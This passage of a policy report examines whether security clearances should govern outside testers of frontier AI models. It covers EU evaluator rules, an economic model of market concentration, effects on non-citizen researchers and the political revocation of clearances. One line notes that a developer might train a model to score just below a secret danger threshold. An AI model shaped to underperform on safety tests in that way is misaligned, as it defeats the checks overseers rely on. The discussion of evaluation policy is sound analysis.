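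Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to request information from a developer. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and can refuse it if it foresees a risk to data security. If the office approves the request, only the few members working on that task see the material.

### Evaluators hired by developers

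Developers will probably commission most outside evaluations in Europe themselves, under a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published to help them comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the obligations for the most advanced models.

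Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers. An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It also needs relevant expertise, sound information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The second is when it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in such a small market, but it gives a developer that dislikes scrutiny little reason to help new evaluators qualify.

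The Code calls for "appropriate access" and defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so RUSI's complaint that the term is undefined is slightly unfair. The Code also gives examples of the access evaluators may need, including access to a model's activations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer still has to decide what access a particular test requires, and the access levels AL1 to AL3 are one attempt to make that decision less arbitrary.

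As of mid-2026, the AI Office had not settled what makes an evaluator qualified or independent. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to an online workshop on the question, planned for July. At that point, an evaluator that wanted to enter the market could read the general criteria but could not be sure it met them.

### Does either system require a clearance?

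The EU's published rules for experts who evaluate models under Article 92 do not mention security clearances. The experts must promise confidentiality and have adequate information security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they no longer protect information adequately.

Members of the scientific panel must also follow the EU's rules on classified information. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) requires a clearance only for information marked EU Confidential or above. For the lowest marking, EU Restricted, a need-to-know and a security briefing are enough. These rules would cover a developer's weights only if officials classified them.

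If an expert did need a clearance, nationality could become a problem. The Commission relies on the security authority of an employee's EU country to investigate that employee. That procedure does not fit an American or British member of the panel.

The European Commission also buys help from private evaluators. The notice for its *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025) lists the contractors' tasks as building tests, running red-teaming exercises and monitoring new dangers, and does not mention a security clearance. The notice is a summary, so the detailed contract terms could still impose security conditions. One part of the work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where contractors without access to classified weapons data may have to rely on public information.

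The closest European equivalent to a clearance is a private background check. Developers that sign the Code promise to run them on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights, and the Code explicitly makes evaluators' access subject to this promise.

| Work | Who decides on access | Screening of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests | The developer | Government vetting for some roles |
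| EU evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission, which can order access | Independence, confidentiality and information security |
| Evaluation under the EU Code | The developer | Expertise, independence and information security, plus background checks for access to unreleased weights |
| US classified hacking benchmark | US officials | Clearance and need-to-know |

### Trusted in Europe, barred in America

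A British clearance does not entitle its holder to see American secrets. US officials would have to agree to release the hacking benchmark to the UK and decide that the person needed to see it. The two governments have shared secrets for decades, including nuclear weapons data under a 1958 agreement, so the UK institute may have a reasonable chance of getting access. A private evaluator in London, or an expert chosen by Brussels for independence from AI companies, would find access much harder to get.

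The export controls imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made no exception for allies. RUSI reports that European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit that month but did not discuss the controls.

The EU's new powers could turn such exclusions into a legal conflict. If the Commission ordered an American developer to show a model's weights to an expert in Brussels while US export controls forbade it, the developer could not comply with both the order and the controls. It might withdraw the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from some of the risk but prevent the expert from testing the model.

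American evaluators have had an easier time in Europe. SecureBio (2026) announced that it had won work for the AI Office as part of a group led by FAR.AI, another American nonprofit. The group also includes Paris-based SaferAI. SecureBio will supply and develop biological tests for three years. It already had a contract with CAISI, so one organization can serve both the US and the EU, at least on unclassified work.

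The EU also favors its own nationals, though less strictly. At least four-fifths of the scientific panel must come from the EU or three closely associated countries, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else, including British experts.

RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage other countries to develop their own models or rely on open ones. Evaluators in those countries could test the open models freely, but they would learn little from this about the closed American models their fellow citizens use.

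### Published rules and classified ones

Because the EU publishes its criteria, evaluators can prepare for scrutiny and developers can challenge a decision. An evaluator can see, for example, that a recent contract with an AI company may count against it. The Commission must also publish the names, CVs and declarations of interest of its panel members. The White House, by contrast, has withheld the names of its trusted partners.

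A government can publish its rules for admitting evaluators without publishing its tests. The Commission's tender asks for evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. The US government could similarly keep its hacking questions secret while publishing the criteria for choosing outside reviewers. It has a better argument for keeping the threshold secret, since a developer that knew the threshold might train its model to score just below it.

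The EU's detailed rules on access and experts took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). It is too early to know whether developers will hand over their weights when asked, or whether enough capable experts will meet the independence rules.

Staff and money may limit the EU more than the law does. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and praised the UK institute for recruiting with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California. In a July 2026 recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) expected about 40 openings for enforcement staff during 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the safety tender at about €9 million, which is less than Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in evaluation every two weeks.

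The EU may eventually get deeper access than the UK institute, but it has no comparable public record of testing.

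## Would a clearance requirement concentrate the evaluation market?

A clearance requirement would probably concentrate the market if it covered all testing of unreleased frontier models. Fewer evaluators would remain, and most of them would be organizations that already do classified work. The United States has no such rule, so this prediction is based on an economic model, figures on who does AI research and comparisons with other industries. A rule that covered only tests involving classified data would change little, because the people who run those tests already need clearances.

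### A simple model of entry

Economists often estimate how many firms a market can support with the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price depends on the total. The model fits evaluators fairly well, because they have to hire staff before they know what developers will pay.

Suppose that all evaluators sell the same kind of test and that developers pay this price for each one:

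P = a − bQ

P is the price of an evaluation, and Q is the number that evaluators sell in total in one contract period. Developers would buy none at price a, and the price falls by b with each additional evaluation. Each evaluation costs c to carry out, and each evaluator also pays a fixed entry cost F.

An evaluator that sells q evaluations makes a profit of (a − bQ − c)q − F. Selling one more earns it a margin of a − bQ − c but lowers the price of its other evaluations by b each. It therefore stops expanding when a − bQ − c = bq. If there are n identical evaluators, Q = nq, which gives:

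q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The margin on each evaluation is then (a − c)/(n + 1), and each evaluator earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before it pays the entry cost. New evaluators keep arriving until these earnings only just cover F. Setting the two equal gives the number of firms:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

The term (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market. It is twice the net benefit that developers would get if evaluators charged only what each test cost them. If it is $36 million per contract period and entering the market costs $1 million, the formula gives √36 − 1, or five firms.

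Now suppose each evaluator needs ten cleared employees, who each cost $25,000 a month and do no other work during the year they wait for clearance. The wait adds $3 million, so F rises to $4 million and the market supports √9 − 1, or two firms. All these dollar figures are assumptions. The table shows what happens when some of them change, with the number of firms rounded down.

| Assumption | Market size | Entry cost | Firms |
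|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance requirement | $36 million | $1 million | 5 |
| Staff wait a year | $36 million | $4 million | 2 |
| Staff wait eight months | $36 million | $3 million | 2 |
| Staff wait a year but do other useful work half the time | $36 million | $2.5 million | 2 |
| Staff wait a year, and the market is four times as large | $144 million | $4 million | 5 |
| No clearance requirement, and the market is four times as large | $144 million | $1 million | 11 |

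In this example, a shorter wait would keep the third firm in the market only if it cut the entry cost to $2.25 million. When the number of firms falls from five to two, the margin on each evaluation doubles and developers buy 20% fewer evaluations.

#### Fewer firms can be better

Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that free entry can attract too many firms when they all sell the same product. A newcomer counts every sale it wins as a gain, but existing firms would have made some of those sales, and society pays the newcomer's entry cost. In a market like the one above, seven firms enter when three would be best.

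With an entry cost of $1 million, the best number of firms in the example is two. Two firms produce a benefit of $14 million after all costs, compared with $12.5 million for five. A government could get the better result by charging each entrant a $3 million license fee, which would keep three firms out and raise money that is still available for public use.

A clearance delay also leaves two firms, but each wastes $3 million on idle staff, so the net benefit falls to $8 million. The waste therefore does more harm than the smaller number of firms, at least in this model.

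Mankiw and Whinston also found that the result can reverse when firms sell different products. A firm with a new kind of product may be unable to charge its full value, so too few such firms may enter. Evaluators do sell different products. Apollo Research looks for scheming and SecureBio tests for biological dangers, so losing either would do more harm than losing one of several identical firms. Their economic model also counts only the benefit to developers, whereas much of the benefit of finding a dangerous AI model goes to everyone else.

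### Where the model misleads

The model assumes many buyers who accept the going price. In reality, a few developers choose the evaluators and often pay them. A large developer could hold prices down even if there were only two evaluators, or keep a third in business by promising it regular work.

Price also matters less than quality, because a cheap evaluation that misses a dangerous ability is worse than an expensive one that finds it. But a developer may not want the most thorough evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. More competition could make this worse if evaluators competed for business by being lenient.

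Some evaluators don't need to recover their costs from customers. METR, for example, has enough donor funding to wait for clearances even if the wait costs $3 million. But donors tend to support organizations they already know, and a new nonprofit would find it much harder to raise money for a year of waiting. Grants may therefore protect established evaluators without keeping the market open to new ones.

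Perhaps most importantly, the model assumes that a firm can hire as many capable people as it wants. If only a few hundred people can do this work well, dividing them among more firms does not produce more evaluations. The damage from a clearance requirement would then depend more on how many of those people could get a clearance than on the number of firms.

### Who would gain

The model treats all evaluators as identical, but some already have clearances. Suppose three cleared firms can enter for $1 million each, while newcomers must pay $4 million. Each of the three earns $2.25 million before entry costs, or $1.25 million after them. A fourth firm would earn only $1.44 million, less than its entry cost, so it stays out and the three keep their profits. If five capable firms already had clearances, the market would still have five firms, though possibly not the same ones as before.

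Defense contractors would have this advantage. Booz Allen, for example, could start work while a newcomer was still looking for a sponsor. It could also hire clearance-eligible staff from evaluators that had to leave the market.

Large consultancies with cleared American businesses would benefit. Accenture has one, but Faculty, the Accenture business that is to red-team Anthropic's models, is British. Accenture might have to give the work to different people, who might not be as good at it.

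Government-commissioned testing would also help companies such as Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of a proposed system in which the government would choose the risks, commission the tests and interpret the results. Scale does not ask for a clearance requirement, but it has worked with CAISI since February 2025, so it would be well placed to win such contracts.

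Scale's ownership also shows that a clearance is a limited test of an evaluator's independence. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. Facility clearance reviewers look for foreign owners and would not object to an American developer owning nearly half of an evaluator.

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) work under a sponsoring US agency. Many national laboratories, including Los Alamos, are FFRDCs. These laboratories have secure buildings and staff with access to nuclear secrets, which private evaluators would struggle to match. But they face restrictions on outside work, so they would probably test models for the government and leave most commercial audits to others.

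### Who would lose

#### Researchers who are not citizens

Non-citizens would lose the most, because they cannot normally get a US personnel clearance. No source gives the citizenship of evaluators' staff, but several suggest that a citizens-only rule would exclude a large part of the talent pool.

According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, people on temporary visas earned 61 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Citizens and permanent residents earned 1,103. Fewer than that could apply for a clearance, because permanent residents are not eligible.

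These doctorates cover all of computing, and many good evaluators have no doctorate. Some graduates on visas will later become citizens. The figure is most useful as a guide to how many recent graduates an evaluation company could hire for cleared work, and recent graduates are an important group for young companies.

Studies of established researchers show where they came from but not their current citizenship. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, from a research center at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States by their publications and citations. It classed 70 percent as foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India. That share includes anyone with a foreign degree, so it could include an American who studied at Oxford. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, so the immigrants among them had had plenty of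 time to become citizens.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in the sample, 87 were still at a US institution six years later.

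Even naturalized citizens might have trouble getting a clearance, since investigators would ask more questions about close relatives in China than about close relatives in Canada. Some applicants would wait longer or be refused, and others might not apply.

The people developers most want to hire are often immigrants too. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab were all immigrants, seven of them born in China. This is a tiny, hand-picked group. But if such people build the models and a citizens-only rule bars their peers from testing them, evaluators will find it harder to match the developers' expertise.

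Founders would face the same problem. According to Lawfare, immigrants have helped launch most of America's top AI startups. Many of those founders may be citizens now, but a founder who isn't a citizen normally could not be the senior manager of a cleared evaluator.

Clearances would not cause all of these losses. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a model's answers can be export-controlled, so showing them to a foreign employee may require a license. US policy is to deny licenses to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Developers may therefore have to keep some employees away from certain tests on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons even without a clearance requirement. A general clearance requirement would extend that exclusion to tests that involve no controlled information, such as tests of whether a model flatters its users.

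#### Foreign evaluators

An American clearance requirement could exclude the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most capable evaluators in the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two sums may cover different periods, but the British institute is clearly larger. It was the only government body outside the United States given access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

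Foreign evaluators have been losing access even without a clearance requirement. The export controls of June 2026 also cut off partner countries' cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In late September, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the UK institute would not get new models from either company. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

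The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called the decision "just the start of what is to come". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, a clearance requirement would formalize an exclusion that was already happening. It would also make that exclusion harder to reverse, because a developer cannot waive a government rule the way it can reverse its own decision about one model.

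#### Universities and small nonprofits

Universities employ many of the people evaluators need. About 74 percent of the leading researchers in CSET's study held university positions while they were publishing. Brundage and colleagues recommend training academics, including graduate students, to take part in audits, because it might otherwise be hard to find enough qualified people without ties to AI companies.

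A clearance requirement would make this plan much harder. Computing departments depend on foreign doctoral students, and academics need to publish. A rich university can set up a separate institution for secret work, as MIT did with Lincoln Laboratory, but a professor with a few students and an original way to test models cannot.

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. They were writing about AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to evaluators. A ten-person nonprofit that looks for one rare kind of failure may have a single grant and no cleared customer to sponsor it for a clearance. It could survive by testing open models, but it would see the most capable closed models only after their release.

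### The harm from having few evaluators

Every evaluator has blind spots, and adding evaluators helps only if they work differently. Suppose each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss it is 9 percent with two evaluators and about 0.2 percent with five. If all five use the same method and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 30 percent.

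In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators use different methods and find things that developers' own teams miss. The same reasoning favors having several outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues say that a broad pool of auditors supports a variety of methods and makes a single point of failure less likely.

Few developers would pay five evaluators to test the same model. A varied market would still help, because developers would not all rely on the same methods. If two evaluators divided six developers equally, a flaw in one evaluator's standard test could affect three developers. Clearances might also make evaluators more alike by favoring people with similar careers in defense and intelligence, though nobody has measured this.

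Having few evaluators would also weaken the public's bargaining power. The government could hardly suspend a careless evaluator if the only alternative had no spare staff. Financial auditing has faced this problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large international firms remained. US prosecutors investigated one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, but settled with it in 2005 instead of prosecuting. Many observers think the prosecutors were afraid of losing another auditor.

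Second opinions would also be harder to get. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could test an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. That requires another qualified auditor with no stake in the result. If only two auditors were qualified, each would know that the other might check its next report, and both could have reason to be lenient.

### The case for a small market

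Auditing tends to concentrate even without clearances. Eight large accounting firms dominated the field in the 1980s, and mergers had cut the number to five before Andersen collapsed. Big clients prefer an auditor with offices in many countries and a name that investors recognize.

Rules on independence could have a similar effect on AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. An evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15 percent, but only six companies signed the September accord. A specialist that worked only for those six could not meet that standard, while a large consultancy with thousands of other clients easily could. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

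A clearance requirement would therefore be only one of several pressures that concentrate the market, but it would favor many of the same large firms as the others do.

A few strong evaluators might also do better work than many weak ones. Each could employ specialists in biology, hacking and model internals, and could more easily withstand losing a client after a critical report. Developers can currently decline to be evaluated. If they had to use a cleared evaluator and there were only two, they would find it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

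Having fewer evaluators could also improve security, since every evaluator with access to unreleased models is another target for thieves. If each had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10 percent with five evaluators and about 4 percent with two. However, a breach at one of the two would probably expose secrets from more developers.

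Large and small evaluators could also work together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. This would preserve some variety in a market with only a few lead firms. But if the specialists needed clearances too, the market for specialist work would also become concentrated, and specialists might come to depend on the lead auditor as small defense subcontractors do on prime contractors.

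#### Would a guaranteed market bring in new firms?

Supporters of a clearance requirement could combine it with a law requiring developers to hire evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see both legal mandates and government purchasing rules as ways to increase demand. More demand would encourage firms to pay the entry cost, as long as they trusted the government not to withdraw the requirement after they had invested. The government withdrew a similar requirement after defense cybersecurity assessors had invested.

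In the example, the market would have to be four times as large to support five firms if they had to wait a year for clearances. A market that size would support 11 firms without the clearance requirement. The guaranteed demand would attract firms, but the requirement would still reduce the number that entered.

Even the effect of demand is less certain than this example implies. Corchón and Fradera's *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* studies the model under more general conditions and finds that greater demand can have the opposite of the expected effect.

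Clearances could increase demand directly if they made developers willing to admit evaluators they now turn away. Developers cite security as a reason for limiting access, so this is possible. But Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access without requiring a government clearance, and no developer has publicly promised to admit any evaluator that obtains one.

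## Could a government use clearances to control evaluators?

A government could use clearances to put pressure on evaluators, because officials can withdraw access in a day, while a court may take months to restore it, if it can at all. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has revoked the clearances of many of its critics and suspended those of some critics' colleagues. No publicly known case involves an AI evaluator. Developers can put similar pressure on evaluators, and the evidence for this comes from AI evaluation itself.

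### What officials could do to an evaluator

Suppose Larkfield, the invented testing company, has its facility clearance and tests a model for the Air Force. Larkfield reports that attackers could easily turn the model against military networks. This annoys an official who wants to deploy the model.

The official could punish Larkfield without doing anything openly hostile. The Air Force could let the company's contract end and decline to sponsor another, and DCSA could then end the clearance because the company no longer needed it. Officials could also be slow to clear a new employee or approve a change of ownership. An ordinary Secret clearance already takes more than six months, so a few extra weeks would probably go unnoticed. Outsiders would struggle to tell punishment from a budget cut or a backlog.

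Suspension is faster and more visible. An agency can suspend a person's access before its investigation has proved anything. If Larkfield's chief executive fills all three posts that require a cleared manager, suspending her could halt the company's classified work until it found a cleared American to replace her. An employee who loses her job during an investigation may never get a decision, because the government normally drops the case once she no longer needs a clearance. If a nervous employer fires her, an unproven suspicion can therefore become a lasting obstacle.

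How much these powers matter depends on how much an evaluator relies on classified work. METR relies on donations and developers' permission, so it would lose little if officials refused to clear it. But if the law required a clearance for all testing of unreleased models, officials could shut down most of an evaluator's business. The evaluator might also have to criticize the agency it depended on, since the NSA director sets the government's hacking threshold and may decide which models reach it.

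### Control over what evaluators publish

Cleared evaluators must submit some of their writing to officials for review before publishing it. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign a lifelong agreement to submit anything they write that might draw on it. People with an ordinary clearance have a narrower duty to ask an official when they are unsure whether something is classified. But the industrial security rules bar a company from publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review the contract specifies.

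The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In the case, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Court let the government take his profits.

Political officials can interfere in prepublication reviews. Ellen Knight, a career official, spent months reviewing a memoir by John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again. Knight later said through her lawyer that political appointees had improperly intervened. Bolton published without final approval, and a judge refused to block the book because copies had already gone out around the world.

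Even if reviewers eventually approved Larkfield's report, the review might take so long that nobody still used the model the company was warning about. If the Air Force contract also involved a developer's unreleased model, the developer might have its own right to redact the report.

Officials could also classify the findings, most easily when the government commissioned the work. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A cleared evaluator can challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but it can't tell the public what the dispute is about.

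Nuclear information can be secret no matter who produced it. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had no clearance and said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A court could similarly block an uncleared evaluator from publishing accurate warhead designs it had obtained from a model.

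### What courts can review

The leading case on clearances is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose part of it and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required one.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had denied him a clearance and whether it could have moved him to a less sensitive job, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that deciding on a clearance involves predicting how someone will behave, and that outsiders are badly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable. It added that courts are reluctant to interfere in such matters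 unless Congress has specifically told them to.

However, the case was about an administrative board's powers under an employment law. Egan did not ask a court to decide whether the Navy had punished him for his opinions. A few months later, in Webster v. Doe, the Court let a gay man who had lost his job at the CIA bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. That case concerned a dismissal, so it did not settle whether judges can hear similar claims about clearances.

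#### Appeals inside the government

Contractors' employees have their own appeal process because of an engineer named William Greene. In the 1950s he lost his clearance, and therefore his job, based on statements from informants he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959, and President Eisenhower created a hearing process the next year.

Under that process, the government must explain its reasons in as much detail as security allows. The employee can reply in writing, bring a lawyer to a hearing before an administrative judge, question most of the witnesses against her and appeal if she loses. An agency head can skip these steps by personally deciding that following them would endanger national security.

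These hearings are for individuals, and Eisenhower's order gives companies no equivalent for a facility clearance. If DCSA invalidated Larkfield's clearance, the company could argue with DCSA, fix the problems DCSA identified, or go to court, where the government would rely on Egan.

Courts may be more willing to enforce an agency's procedures than to second-guess its judgment. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order requiring intelligence agencies to allow appeals by officers who lost their jobs over assignments related to diversity programs. That ruling also concerned dismissals, and a right to appeal offers less protection when the agency that made the decision also hears the appeal.

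### Revocations and the critics who challenged them

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Bolton's clearance and those of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop during the 2020 election. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton. According to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026), he said in the order that their access was "no longer in the national interest." Another 37 current and former officials lost their clearances that August.

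Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list, challenged the revocation of his clearance in court. He represents whistleblowers, including the one whose disclosures led to Trump's first impeachment, and needs a clearance for some of his cases. On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to restore his clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) quotes his finding that the case involved "retribution" against a lawyer for representing people who complained about the government.

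In a preliminary ruling, Ali found that Zaid would probably win on free speech and fair procedure. The administration said it would obey the ruling while it appealed, but Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the administration did not rule out another attempt by intelligence agencies to revoke his clearance. By then Zaid had been without his clearance for about nine months. An evaluator that lost access for that long could miss two or three generations of models.

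The revocation of Frank Kendall's clearance in August 2026 is harder to interpret. The Pentagon said that Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary, had given the media classified information about Air Force One, which would be an obvious reason to revoke a clearance (CBS News, *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*, 2026). Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and sees the decision as retaliation. He planned to sue alongside others who had lost clearances under Trump (Stassis, *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026).

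### Orders against whole organizations

#### SentinelOne

On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs. Krebs had run CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, during Trump's first term and had publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The order also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked, pending a review.

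SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that the fight was his, not the company's.

The SentinelOne order is the closest known case to an attack on an AI evaluator, because it affected security specialists who had no part in the dispute. SentinelOne could manage without cleared staff because most of its customers didn't require them. A small evaluator in the same position might have had to choose between keeping its best-known critic of the government and keeping its government contract.

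#### Law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump issued orders against five large law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The firms had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders suspended the clearances of the firms' lawyers and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. The orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

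Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work in a deal with the White House. Eight other firms made similar deals without waiting for an order, and the nine together promised $940 million. Their decisions show how a threat to a few organizations can influence many others. But clearances were only part of the threat, and the firms may have been more afraid of losing clients.

The other four firms sued, and four judges each permanently blocked an order. In the Jenner & Block case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes the orders as aimed at firms that did not bow to the administration's "political orthodoxy".

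The government appealed, announced in March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, and then changed its mind. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took up the firms' and Zaid's cases on May 14. A government lawyer argued that courts can't review the president's reasons for revoking a clearance, even if the reason is someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

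The government also asked the court to judge each part of the orders separately, so the suspensions could stand even if the rest were struck down. James Pearce, a lawyer who followed the argument, considered this one of the government's best chances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the clearance dispute at all. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

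The court could also reject an order that suspends everyone at a firm without individual assessments, but still refuse to review a decision about one person. Officials normally assess each clearance holder against 13 guidelines, covering matters such as debts, foreign ties and criminal conduct. This middle course would protect evaluators from an order like the one against SentinelOne, but it would do little for an employee whose file contained a plausible excuse for suspension, such as an old debt.

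### The dispute over Anthropic

The administration has also punished an AI developer, though with a procurement measure rather than a clearance. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation restricts what the government and its contractors may buy from a company.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop these restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate.

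The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

| | Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused in April to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | Struck the designation down on August 27 | Upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 |

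#### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She also found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before punishing it.

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo dated after Hegseth's announcement. It relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military had installed them, but the government later conceded that the company had no such access. The remaining justification was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

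Lin noted several facts that made this hard to believe. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after the announcement, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

DCSA had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while similar restrictions on military use were in force. The clearance helped Anthropic in court as evidence that officials had trusted the company, but it did not stop the designation. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a clearance to protect it from a political dispute.

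Anthropic's customers reacted quickly. More than 100 businesses contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Developers that sell to the government might drop an evaluator just as quickly if officials called it a risk.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI suppliers. An evaluator that simply failed to win another contract would therefore have a weaker case than Anthropic, which could cite officials' insults and threats as evidence.

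#### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel ruled in September that the Pentagon could cite national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

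The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A developer could pose this risk without a back door, by altering a model before delivering it. But this is true of any developer, which is one reason Lin had found the government's fear of Anthropic in particular unconvincing.

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, and Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the other designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

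The dispute led the Energy Department, whose experts had tested Claude's nuclear knowledge, to begin reviewing its contracts with Anthropic. A government can therefore put a useful safety test at risk without meaning to punish anyone for the test's results.

### The government's side

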